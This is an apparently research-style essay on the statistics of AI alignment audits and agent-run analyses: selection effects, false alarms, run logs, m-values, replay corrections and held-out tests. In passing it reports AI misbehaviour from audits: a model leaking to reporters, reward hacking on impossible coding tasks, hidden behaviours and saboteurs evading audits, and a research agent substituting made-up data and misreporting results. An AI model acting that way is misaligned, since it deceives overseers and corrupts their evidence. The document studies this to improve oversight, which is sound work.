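*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4.1, managing a simulated city's water supply, emailed reporters about unfair distribution during a drought. The auditor had just added a file of press contacts to the output of one of the model's tools, which Bowman and colleagues themselves call somewhat gratuitous. The case shows that GPT-4.1 can leak to the press when it has instructions to act autonomously and a list of reporters, but not that it would do so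 without them.

A claim about how often the behaviour occurs is much weaker. One case in 10,000 conversations gives an estimated rate of 0.01 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The interval is valid only if the conversations are a random sample of those the reader cares about. An audit's conversations are not, because researchers write the seeds to provoke bad behaviour and the auditor adapts to whatever seems promising. Anthropic says Petri's overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, and Bowman and colleagues call the absolute values in their audit "not meaningful" because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 seeds.

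Small decisions about the setup can greatly change the measured rate. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to measure *reward hacking*, which in their tests meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. They paired two auditor models with two target models and scored the transcripts from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditor records of the target model's behavior on a related benchmark, the average score rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving it only the abstract of the benchmark's paper produced most of the same increase. An example codebase, meant to make the scenarios more realistic, lowered the average from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another.

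Each of these setups is defensible, so a researcher could pilot several, keep the one that best elicits the behaviour, and report the rate from that setup. This can be useful for finding examples, but it is a poor way to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests, so the problem may be worse for some behaviours than for others.

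Choosing a scenario after seeing the results inflates its measured rate in the same way. Suppose the 10,000 conversations consist of 1,000 scenarios with ten runs each, and the behaviour has a true rate of 1 per cent in every scenario. About four scenarios will show it in two or more of their ten runs. An agent that picks out the worst scenario will therefore report a rate of at least 20 per cent, or at least 20 times the true rate. Running that scenario another 100 times would correct the mistake with little extra computation.

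### Causes and comparisons

Explaining why the model deleted its logs leaves the most room for forking paths. The system prompt may have mentioned a shutdown, the simulated user may have been rude, and the task may have been impossible. A reader who knows the outcome can make any of these a plausible cause. Agents can also misread clear evidence. One AuditBench model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

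A rare behaviour also makes a bad explanation hard to refute. Suppose the scenario produces the deletion 1 per cent of the time, and the agent removes the mention of a shutdown and runs the scenario 20 more times. There is an 82 per cent chance that the deletion never appears, even if the mention of a shutdown had nothing to do with it. An agent that treats this absence as evidence will confirm almost any cause it tries. To test a cause this way, it would first have to find a version of the scenario in which the behaviour is common enough for a decrease to be visible.

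Anthropic followed a better procedure when it studied *whistleblowing*, in which a model, on its own initiative, discloses an organisation's apparent wrongdoing. Researchers read transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, picked out four factors that might encourage the behaviour, and then tested those factors in controlled experiments, using new conversations with several models. Models sometimes tried to report explicitly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in candy. This suggests that they were responding partly to the story's structure, which a single transcript about a real crime could not have shown.

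Comparing two models avoids some of these problems. If both face the same seeds, auditor and judge, an arbitrary choice of seeds affects both. Anthropic says that relative scores are generally informative, and Bowman and colleagues found that clear differences in scores usually reflected differences they could see in the transcripts. Selecting extremes is also fairer when both models have had the same number of chances to produce something alarming.

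One transcript is still far too little to show that two models differ. Suppose that in 10,000 conversations each, model A produces one deletion and model B produces none. If both models were equally likely to delete, a single deletion would come from model A half the time. If there were five deletions, all five would come from model A about 3 per cent of the time.

Large audits also offer many comparisons to choose from. Petri has 36 default scoring dimensions, and its first public test covered 14 models, which makes 3,276 possible comparisons between two models on one dimension. If the models were all alike, about 164 of these would be significant at the 5 per cent level. Anthropic plotted 12 of the dimensions in the main text and put the rest in an appendix. It also used five models as both auditors and judges and averaged the results, after seeing slight evidence that some judges favour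 their own model family.

The number of audit conversations can make a comparison look more precise than it is. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare ways of filtering training data, with 1,500 audits for each. The audits covered only 15 kinds of failure, with 100 seeds for each, and scores within a kind tended to be correlated. If that correlation were just 0.1, the 1,500 audits would carry about as much information as 138 independent ones. The average score was 2.91 for the new filter, 2.95 with no filtering, and 3.04 after discarding half the data at random. The researchers claim that their filter beats random discarding, but not that it beats no filtering.

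A shared setup can also affect two models differently. When Slater and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the example codebase lowered sycophancy scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash and raised them for Grok 4.5. Each combination had only 20 conversations, and the team does not present these differences as separate findings. But if the effect is real, the gap between the two models depends on a choice unrelated to either model.

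### Finding nothing

If all 10,000 conversations had been harmless, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour would be 0.03 per cent, but only for conversations like the ones in the audit. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Ten thousand conversations in which nobody mentions working at Anthropic would not reveal this behaviour, so the variety of situations matters more than the number of conversations. The default agent rarely found the behaviour, whereas a tool that made the target model write its own user messages exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker training against confession.

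The strength of a clean audit as evidence depends on how often the audit detects hidden behaviour when it is present. Suppose one model in five has a hidden behaviour and the audit never flags a model without one. If the audit detects 70 per cent of the models that have one, as Anthropic's red-teaming agent did with planted behaviours, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 20 to 7 per cent. Agents succeeded in only 22 per cent of runs on AuditBench's hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. At that detection rate, a clean result lowers the probability only to 16 per cent. A clean result would be even weaker evidence if a model detected the audit and behaved well until it ended.

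Selection can also produce a reassuring result. A developer that dislikes an alarming score can decide that the scenarios were unrealistic, add an example codebase and run the audit again. If the score falls, it might be more accurate, because the target model may behave better in realistic settings. The codebase might also have distracted the auditor. If the developer would have kept the original setup after a good score, the second audit is a forking path too.

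### The case for accepting false alarms

One argument for tolerating false alarms in an audit is that missing a saboteur is much worse than investigating an innocent model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong reason to fear misses. In most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but a wrongly reassuring safety assessment can lead a developer to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone notices the error, and the result could be catastrophic.

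The argument can be put in numbers. Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $M$ the cost of ignoring a real one and $A$ the cost of pursuing a false one. Pursuing it is worthwhile when $pM>(1-p)A$, which means when

$$p>\frac{A}{A+M}.$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, an auditor should pursue anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. The deleted logs easily pass this test, since someone can read the transcript in minutes and rerun the scenario for a few dollars. The argument seems right for the decision to look further.

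An audit's alarms must carry information. Suppose one model in 100 is a saboteur and the audit catches every one. If the false positive rate is 5 per cent, a flagged model has a 17 per cent chance of being a saboteur. If the rate is 78 per cent, which the test by Treutlein and colleagues cannot exclude, the chance is 1.3 per cent, barely above the 1 per cent chance before the audit.

False alarms can also cause misses. The 50 most alarming transcripts from Petri drew AuditBench's agent away from behaviours it would otherwise have found, and erratic misbehaviour hid two of the three saboteurs from the automated summary. Human reviewers also have limited time. Bowman had two hours for five models, but if a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of 10,000 conversations, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each flag needs about 17 hours to clear them.

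Except for claims that something can happen, most false alarms also give false reassurance about something else. If an audit wrongly finds model A worse than model B, it makes B look safer than it is. If an audit gets the cause of a behaviour wrong, the developer can end up making a repair that fixes nothing and believing the problem has gone. A false report that a new auditing tool works makes every clean audit with that tool seem more convincing than it should.

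Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of compelling but mistaken result. They argue that training agents to win human approval will concentrate the remaining errors where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, and that agents with shared weights and training data will tend to make the same errors. Their argument supports stricter checks on agents' reports, including the alarming ones. A developer can use a 1 per cent suspicion to decide which transcripts to read or rerun, and still require much stronger evidence before announcing a rate, a cause or a ranking.

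## Recording the whole search and running it again

An agent's report describes the analysis the agent chose. To judge that analysis, a reader needs to know what else the agent tried, and the software that runs the agent can easily save all of it.

### What a run log should contain

A useful run log contains every hypothesis the agent considered, every specification it ran and every result, including those from runs that crashed or that the agent discarded. It also contains each version of the prompt, when and why the agent stopped, and the number of agents that worked on the same question. A gap in any of these can hide a selection effect. If a team runs ten agents and keeps only the log of the most successful one, a reader will misjudge the search even if every line of that log is accurate. Prompt revisions belong in the log because someone who rewords a prompt after a disappointing result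 has made a choice that depends on the data.

The order of events matters too. Gunsilius and colleagues classified the steps GPT-6-Luna took in about 2,900 reruns on the fast-food data. In nearly 98 per cent of them, the agent ran an analysis before it wrote any script file. In about 24 per cent, it edited the script containing its final analysis after it had started writing the report. Neither is misconduct, but a reader who has only the finished script and the report cannot tell that either happened.

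The log should come from the software around the agent, because the agent's own account can leave things out. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that maps the choices made in large collections of AI-written analyses. The tool links each line of code that carries out a choice to any sentence in the write-up that describes that choice. Some choices appear in the code but not in the write-up, and the paper calls these *silent decisions*. For example, an agent makes a silent decision when it drops every row with a missing value and doesn't mention it.

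A standard form with a box for each kind of choice would also miss things. Balaji and colleagues point out that when Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 items from their AI analyses into a fixed list of categories, about a third did not fit. Keeping the raw code and output and sorting them later is safer.

ForkSCOPE also keeps track of its own prompts by storing each model response under a hash, a short code computed from the prompt, the model, the input and the required answer format. Any change to the wording produces a different hash. An interpretability team could likewise use hashes to show that all the runs in its log started from the same question.

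### Whether logs help a checker

Few people will read a log of hundreds of specifications, so the first reader will often be another AI system. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how much the log helps an AI checker. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that do machine-learning research from first idea to finished paper. These systems train and test their own models instead of explaining a target model, but they too run many experiments and report a few.

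The checker looked for four flaws: a poor choice of benchmark, leakage of test data into training, misuse of metrics, and selective reporting of good results. For each flaw it judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. It worked once from the paper alone and once from the paper, the logs and the code.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| All four flaws: correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
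| All four flaws: flawed projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| All four flaws: sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| Selective reporting: correct verdicts | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Selective reporting: flawed projects caught | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| Selective reporting: sound projects wrongly flagged | 25.0% | 27.0% |

With only the paper, the checker did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code more than doubled the share of selective reporting it caught, with almost no change in false alarms.

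A false alarm rate of 27 per cent is still high, and it would matter more outside the experiment, where fewer than half of all projects may be selective. If 100 of 1,000 projects were selective, the checker would flag 67 of them and 243 of the 900 sound ones, so only about 22 per cent of its flags would be right. An editor could use the flags to decide which logs to read first, but a flag would not be good grounds for rejecting a paper.

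The gain is hard to generalize for two reasons. Some flaws were rare or absent in the real projects, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand, for example by changing the code so that the training data included the test data and editing the logs to match. Flaws that arise naturally may leave less evidence. On the other hand, the checker ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably read the logs better. A current model could not do much better with the paper alone if the paper omits the relevant facts.

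### Selection by test score

The same study directly tests the effect of selection. Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into a training set for fitting a model, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set for measuring the chosen version once. If they also use the test set to choose, the final score is too high, for the same reason that the best of many noisy scores is.

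Both systems use a language model to score finished experiments and pick one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave this scorer sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else, so the experiment with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result. A scorer that ignored test results would have made the same choices as before.

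Agent Laboratory chose the experiment with the best training and validation results in 78.5 per cent of 200 trials before the reversal and 43.5 per cent after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the share fell from 82 to 31.5 per cent. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results and the best test score in 49 per cent of trials, up from none. Some of the shift is defensible, since a test score far below the validation score can be a sign that something went wrong, but that does not explain choosing an experiment that did badly on everything except the test.

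As with InterpAgent's ranking of explanations, this selection comes from the design of the system, so it would happen even if the language model had no tendency to make its results look impressive. A reader of the finished paper would see one experiment with a good test score.

In the logs and code, Luo and colleagues also found a problem they had not been looking for. They had randomly flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels, so no method could expect accuracy above about 80 or 70 per cent, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded that limit in 5 of 20 runs and reached 100 per cent in three of them. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, but had not looked at the test labels. The papers did not always mention the substitution.

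### What a complete log leaves out

A log covers only the runs someone chose to log. Suppose a researcher runs an agent, dislikes the result, deletes the folder and starts again with a slightly different prompt. The log of the last attempt can be complete and still omit the earlier ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may fail when misuse is not logged. A count of runs kept by someone else, such as the company that hosts the model, would be harder for the researcher to edit.

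A log also covers only the data the agent had. In the earlier notation, it records $\varphi(y)$ for one dataset $y$, but forking paths concern what $\varphi$ would have been for other datasets. If an agent glances at the data, sees one striking pattern and tests only that, its log will be short and contain no discarded results. Judged only by the number of tests, its finding will look better than that of an agent that ran 14 tests and reported them all.

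The agent's comments in the log also cannot establish whether its results affected its choices. In its log for the immigration brief, GPT-6-Luna described its six regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model", but reruns on resampled data showed that the results did affect its choice. The comment may have been sincere, but an agent can tell no better than its readers what it would have done with data it never saw.

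Researchers, however, can rerun an agent from the beginning as often as they like. They can either keep the data fixed and vary the analysis, or keep the agent and its instructions fixed and vary the data.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues keep the data fixed. Their *m-value*, short for multiverse value, measures how extreme a reported result is among all the results that defensible analyses of the same data could have given. Let $T(A)$ be the result of analysis $A$, let $t_0$ be the reported result, and let $\Pi$ be a probability distribution over defensible analyses. Then

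$$m(t_0)=2\min\{\Pr\nolimits_{A\sim\Pi}[T(A)\le t_0],\ \Pr\nolimits_{A\sim\Pi}[T(A)\ge t_0]\}.$$

The m-value is twice the smaller of two shares, the share of analyses with results at least as high as the reported one and the share with results at least as low. If the reported analysis were a random draw from $\Pi$, its m-value would be below 0.05 about 5 per cent of the time.

Finding $\Pi$ is difficult because human researchers rarely write down everything they consider. Miao and colleagues estimate it with a procedure they call *Agentic Bootstrap*. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one. Several agents work under each persona, and the system logs every specification they fit, including those they do not report. Other agents then repair and review the specifications, and the specifications that pass make up the estimate of $\Pi$.

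For the immigration question, 60 agents fitted about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 remained. The middle 95 per cent of Z values (the estimate divided by its standard error) ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so defensible analyses of one dataset ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Measured as effect sizes, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as the confidence interval of a typical single analysis, so the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than the sampling of people and countries did. The whole set cost about $100, and anyone can reuse it to check other claims about the same question.

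Miao and colleagues used it to check 897 specifications from the 42 human teams. If these had been random draws from $\Pi$, about 5 per cent would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5 per cent did. The share was 40 per cent among the statistically significant human results and 16.7 per cent among the agents' significant results. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. Some of the excess may instead arise because the agents searched a narrower range, since about 20 per cent of the human specifications used kinds of statistical model that the agents never tried.

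An m-value depends on which agents are in the comparison group. Suppose 88 of the 4,392 specifications gave a result at least as high as some claim. That is 2 per cent, so the m-value is 0.04 and the claim looks extreme. Suppose 20 added agents with a more strongly pro-immigration persona then contribute 1,464 specifications, and 10 per cent of those are at least as high as the claim. The m-value rises to 0.08, although neither the claim nor the data has changed. The choice of personas is thus another forking path, and a team can choose personas that make its own claim look typical. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the personas, the prompts and the software around the agent, and they recommend fixing and reporting all of these.

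The choice of agent mattered less in their own check. When they rebuilt the comparison group with OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.4, the new group agreed with the original on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93 per cent of the human results. But both models came from the generation that responded to personas. Newer models ignored the same personas, so the method may no longer get agents to try the full range of analyses it should cover.

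A typical result can also have been selected. Gunsilius and colleagues collected 811 analyses from 60 GPT-6-Luna runs and calculated an m-value of 0.23 for the immigration brief. That value is unremarkable, although the agent had demonstrably favoured the brief's analysis when it looked significant. An m-value also does not protect against a chance pattern in the data. If an unlucky sample pushes nearly every analysis in the same direction, a false claim in that direction will look typical.

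### The replay correction

Gunsilius and colleagues keep the agent and the prompt fixed and vary the data. They aim for a p-value that remains valid after the agent has chosen what to test.

Let $q$ be the reported analysis, $p_q$ its p-value, and $Q$ the analysis that the agent chooses on a given dataset. If there is no effect and someone fixed $q$ in advance, then $p_q$ falls at or below any value $u$ with probability $u$. But readers see $p_q$ only for datasets on which the agent chose $q$. They need the probability of such a small p-value among those datasets, and Bayes' rule gives it:

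$$\Pr(p_q\le u\mid Q=q)=\Pr(p_q\le u)\,\frac{\Pr(Q=q\mid p_q\le u)}{\Pr(Q=q)}=u\,\lambda(u).$$

The ratio $\lambda$ is how often the agent chooses $q$ when $q$ looks at least this favourable, divided by how often it chooses $q$ overall. The corrected p-value is the reported p-value $u$ multiplied by $\lambda$. If the results don't influence the choice, $\lambda$ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. If the agent chooses $q$ only when it looks at least this favourable, $\lambda$ is $1/u$ and the corrected p-value is 1, which is right because the agent would never have reported a weaker result.

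The formula agrees with the simpler calculations for independent tests. Suppose an agent runs two independent tests and reports the smaller p-value. If the first p-value is $t$, the agent reports it with probability $1-t$, the chance that the second is larger. Averaging this over $t$ from 0 to $u$ and summing over the two tests gives $\lambda(u)=2-u$. A reported 0.05 therefore becomes $0.05 \times 1.95 = 0.0975$, the chance of at least one false hit in two tests. The advantage of $\lambda$ is that we can estimate it from reruns without knowing how many tests the agent ran.

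The researchers first run the program that the agent wrote for its final analysis on many random subsamples of the data. They split the subsamples into those where the p-value is at or below the reported one and those where it is above. Then they restart the agent with its original prompt on some subsamples of each kind and count how often it chooses the same analysis. Running the saved program takes almost no time by comparison. In some of these experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its program took to run.

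The subsamples have to look like ordinary data. Sampling with replacement, as in the usual bootstrap, would create duplicate rows that an agent could notice, so the researchers sample without replacement. In early trials, agents spent time trying to explain why the sample size in the documentation did not match the data, so the researchers now change the documented size to match.

For the immigration brief, the reported p-value was 0.0123. GPT-6-Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 reruns where it looked at least that favourable (15.8 per cent) and in 32 of 500 where it did not (6.4 per cent). Pooling the 1,000 reruns would overstate how often the agent chooses this analysis, because the researchers deliberately oversampled the favourable cases, which make up only 1.23 per cent of datasets when there is no effect. With the right weights,

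$$\Pr(Q=q)=0.0123\times0.158+0.9877\times0.064\approx0.065,\qquad \lambda=\frac{0.158}{0.065}\approx2.42.$$

The corrected p-value is $0.0123\times2.42\approx0.030$, so the result is still significant after correcting for the agent's selection. If the reported p-value had been 0.03 with the same ratio, the corrected value would have been about 0.073, which is not significant.

### How well the correction works

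Gunsilius and colleagues first checked the reruns against a known answer. They gave GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions on the immigration data and an exact rule for choosing one. They used three different rules, and under each the model reported the same regression on the full data, with a p-value of 0.026. The exact values in the table come from applying each rule mechanically to 20,000 subsamples.

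| Rule for choosing | $\lambda$ from reruns | Corrected p-value | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report this regression | 1.00 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative of the 108 | 1.38 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report this one if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 14.31 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

A reader who saw only the regression could not tell these cases apart. The middle row also shows that correcting for the number of tests can be too severe. Multiplying the p-value of 0.026 by 108 would make the result non-significant, but accounting for the choice of the most negative of 108 regressions raised it only to about 0.035, presumably because regressions on the same data tend to give similar results.

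The larger test used agents that were free to choose. On the simulated job programme, which had no effects, a correction based on 640 reruns per report cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of significant results from 98 to 5.1 per cent, close to the intended 5. On the three published datasets with shuffled or invented treatments, a correction based on 240 reruns per report cut the rate from 97.1 to 5.9 per cent. The samples were small, at 99 and 102 reports, so the true corrected rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 per cent.

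Where the researchers could estimate the multiplier $\lambda$, its median was 19 on the simulated data and 15 on the published datasets. With a multiplier of 19, a reported p-value has to be below about 0.0026 to remain significant after correction. Some real effects therefore lose significance, as the simulations with a true effect on employment showed. In 12 of the 99 datasets with the smaller effect, the agent led with an outcome that the programme did not affect, so part of that loss comes from the agent's choices rather than the correction.

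The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The prompt must not depend on the data. If a person rewords it after seeing a result, the reruns reproduce only the agent's part of the selection.
- The chosen analysis must be valid on its own. Reruns do not repair a wrong standard error or a bug.
- The data must consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries. The method does not yet cover time series or maps.
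- The agent must respond to results in a subsample much as it does in the full data, although subsamples are smaller and noisier. In most of the simulations they were a tenth of the size.
- The agent must return to the same analysis reasonably often. With the open-ended prompt on the simulated data, it did so in about 10 per cent of favourable reruns and 0.3 per cent of the others. In 19 of the 99 reports it never did, which left no estimate at all, and the researchers set the p-value to 1.
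- The agent must describe its analysis accurately, and someone must judge correctly whether two descriptions match. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "Trust your agent", and for the fast-food data they had a stronger model check the matches.

More reruns do not help with most of these. They give a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves on subsamples, which is of little use if it behaves differently on the full data.

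### Why agents cannot correct their own results

Many agents correct for multiple tests without being asked, but reruns are still needed because the agent decides which tests to count. As the fast-food reruns showed, it lists the tests it ran, and different data would have led to a different list.

Even with a list fixed in advance, a Bonferroni correction would multiply every p-value by the same number, whereas $\lambda$ differs between analyses. An analysis that the agent uses by default, whatever the results, needs hardly any correction. One that the agent reports rarely, and mostly when it is significant, can need a correction factor larger than the length of the list.

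Agents are also inconsistent about when they correct for multiple tests. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at 49 simulated datasets that contained a real effect and for which GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis. The agent corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and did not correct at all in the other nine. It kept 30 of the 49 findings. A correction based on how the agent behaved on fresh data without effects kept 39, including all 30. The nine findings that the agent had wrongly rejected had uncorrected p-values between 0.003 and 0.02. In other runs, the agent kept three findings with p-values in the same range only because it had not corrected them.

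An agent's correction can still be a useful warning, but readers may not see it. In the null simulations, GPT-6-Luna corrected only 58 per cent of its significant findings, and each of the four agents gave the corrected p-value in the opening of at most a quarter of its significant reports.

### Rerunning an interpretability agent

These methods come from work on ordinary datasets, but a hypothetical example shows how they might apply to an interpretability agent. A researcher gives an agent 1,000 sentences, drawn at random from a large collection, and asks what one attention head does. The agent tries several ideas, then reports that removing the head worsens the target model's predictions more in sentences about buying something than in other sentences, with a p-value of 0.01.

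In the replay correction, the sentences correspond to the people in a trial. The researcher saves the agent's patching script, draws random sets of 100 sentences and runs the script on each. The researcher then restarts the agent on 200 sets where the difference looks at least as significant as the original and on 200 where it does not. Suppose the agent settles on purchases in 30 of the first 200 sets (15 per cent) and 4 of the other 200 (2 per cent). Then $\lambda$ is about 7 and the corrected p-value is 0.07. The agent had noticed purchases largely because they stood out in those 1,000 sentences. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, the 400 reruns would cost about $670, plus the computing time for the patching.

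The m-value is harder to transfer because the immigration analyses all estimated the same thing, the effect of immigration on welfare support. If the researcher ran 60 agents with different expectations on the same 1,000 sentences and collected every comparison they made, the agents would be testing different ideas about purchases, names or word order. A correct explanation should produce a stronger result than the wrong ones, so an extreme result could be a sign that the explanation is correct. The comparison makes sense only after the researcher has settled on the claim about purchases. The agents could then vary details such as the replacement prompt, the measure and the method of averaging to show whether the claim depends on them.

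Several things could break the replay correction as well:

- Interpretability agents usually write their own prompts. There is then no fixed dataset to resample, and each rerun produces new data. The researcher would have to restrict the agent to a supplied pool of sentences, which takes away one of its main strengths.
- Sentences made from templates are not independent. If the 1,000 sentences came from 20 templates, there are only 20 units to sample, and a tenth of them is two.
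- Many agents report a judge's score instead of a p-value. The researcher would first have to turn the explanation into a test with a known false positive rate.
- Explanations in prose rarely repeat exactly. "Purchases", "transactions" and "sentences with a price" might be one finding or three, and $\lambda$ depends on how the researcher counts them.
- If the agent also chose which head to study, the reruns must start before that choice. It may then return to the same head so rarely that there is nothing to count.

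Memory is a less obvious problem. An agent that remembers a published account of the head, as Claude Opus 4.1 did with head 9.9, may give the same answer on every set of sentences, in which case $\lambda$ is 1 and the p-value is unchanged. That is correct for the agent's own choice. But if the original researchers found their explanation by searching the same sentences, their selection still affects the result, and rerunning the agent will not reveal it.

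## Testing a fixed hypothesis on held-out data

The replay correction takes hundreds of reruns because the agent chose its analysis and tested it on the same data. If new data are available, one test can replace the reruns. In the earlier notation, the agent explores a dataset $y_1$ and settles on a specification $\varphi(y_1)$, and the researcher then computes $T(y_2;\varphi(y_1))$ on separate data $y_2$. The specification cannot depend on $y_2$, so the p-value is valid however many ideas the agent tried beforehand.

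This is a *confirmation test*, and $y_2$ is *held-out data*. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent explores freely, on data that will play no part in the final test.
2. The researcher freezes the hypothesis, the test and the pass mark in a dated record that no one can change without leaving a trace.
3. A saved script runs the test once on the held-out data.
4. The researcher reports the result, whatever it is.

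In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) followed these steps to study a common mistake in which a language model gets one plus or minus sign wrong but does the rest of a calculation correctly. They used 1,000 cases to find the layers that write the sign and a direction in the activations that carries it. They then froze their predictions and pass marks in git, which records every change to a file, before scoring 2,253 new cases. Of the 29 checks, 23 passed, and they also reported the six that failed.

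In Llama 3.3 70B, subtracting the sign direction reversed 13 of 14 held-out errors of one kind. This result is compatible with a true rate of 66 to nearly 100 per cent. In Phi-4, the sign appeared just as late in the network, but the same intervention changed almost nothing. A team free to choose its model after seeing the results could have presented Llama as typical.

Software can enforce the order of the steps, which matters when an agent can access the files. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of what neural networks learn about fluid flow, describes code that blocked access to a held-out set unless the *preregistration*, the plan recorded in advance, existed and was unmodified. A frozen script opened each set once.

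A public record is especially useful when a prediction turns out wrong. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) predicted that a geometric property called holonomy would be stronger where a sparse autoencoder's features are active, and found the reverse in Google's Gemma. The decision rule and the smallest effect that would count were already on record, so readers can check that nobody adjusted the analysis to get that result.

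### One feature and 100 pairs of sentences

Suppose an agent concludes that a feature responds to informal French. To test this, a researcher plans to compare pairs of French sentences that have the same content, one informal and one formal. The explanation succeeds on a pair if the feature is more active on the informal sentence. The researcher considers a success rate of 70 per cent too low to be useful and hopes for 85 per cent. Before generating any pairs, the researcher freezes:

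- the exact wording of the explanation;
- the model and instructions that will write the pairs, and a rule for discarding bad pairs without looking at the activations;
- the measure of activation, such as the highest value on any token;
- the number of pairs and the pass mark;
- the circumstances in which the test is invalid, such as a crash or too many discarded pairs.

The pass marks below keep the chance that a 70 per cent explanation passes at or under 5 per cent.

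| Pairs | Successes needed | Chance that a 70% explanation passes | Chance that an 85% explanation passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 1% | 14% |
| 20 | 18 | 4% | 40% |
| 50 | 41 | 4% | 79% |
| 100 | 78 | 5% | 98% |

InterpAgent writes twelve prompts of each kind per hypothesis, which would be far too few here because a good explanation would usually fail the test. A hundred pairs are enough for this purpose, but distinguishing an 85 per cent explanation from an 80 per cent one would take many more.

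With 77 successes out of 100, the explanation fails. The researcher should report both the failure and the number, because 77 successes are compatible with a true rate between about 68 and 85 per cent. The agent may then study the 23 misses and narrow its explanation, for example to informal French about technology. The narrower explanation is a new hypothesis and needs to be tested on new pairs. The report should still include the first failure.

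Retesting an explanation raises its chance of passing at least once, even if each test uses new pairs. A 70 per cent explanation has about a 5 per cent chance of passing each test, so over five tests it would have a 22 per cent chance of passing at least once. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of how code-writing models repair their own mistakes, allows only one fresh confirmation test for an effect found during exploration. The rule applied to two unplanned comparisons with p-values of 0.0025 and 0.0020. Both would have survived a correction for all ten possible comparisons, but the study treated them only as reasons to run a new test.

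If an agent brings 20 explanations to the confirmation stage, the researcher has to correct for 20 tests, but not for the thousands of ideas the agent dropped earlier. A ledger of every frozen prediction makes the count easy to check. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which studies the rules that language models keep or lose during training, publishes a ledger with separate columns for predictions that passed, failed or could not be scored. Predictions that could not be scored stay in their column, so a broken experiment cannot later be counted as a success.

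### What fresh prompts cost and what they leave unchanged

Interpretability researchers have little excuse for testing an explanation only on the prompts that suggested it. The target model has not changed since the exploration, and running 200 new short sentences through it usually takes less than a minute.

Fresh data take more work to collect when the behaviour is rare. Gemma 3 27B seldom makes a sign error when computing a determinant, so Agarwal and colleagues needed 4,050 problems to collect about 200 usable errors, whereas 675 problems were enough for Qwen 2.5 72B. Testing an audit finding that appears once in 1,000 conversations would take thousands of new conversations. Claims about training are even harder to test, because each new data point requires training another model. *Natural Ungrokking* describes three extra training runs, with different random starting points, that were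 set aside for a later replication without anyone looking at the results.

Any fault in how the experimenter makes or scores prompts also carries over to new ones. Suppose the model that writes the French sentences tends to make the informal ones about broken phones and the formal ones about contracts. The feature might then respond to phones, and a hundred new pairs from the same generator would support the wrong explanation again. A biased judge or measure, such as the one in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study that scored a short label higher than a fuller human explanation, will be just as biased on new prompts.

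The researcher can reduce these risks by varying more than the prompts. For example, they could take sentences from forums and newspapers instead of a generator, use a judge from another developer, and run a steering test alongside the activation test. They also have to choose these variations before seeing the results, or the variations become further forks.

### How a held-out set wears out

People often use a held-out set more than once. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives the example of machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit models and see their scores on the same hidden data. Once a team changes its model in response to a score, the model depends on the hidden data. Public scores can then keep rising while true performance stays the same. The overlap between development and testing in Anthropic's auditing game carries a similar risk.

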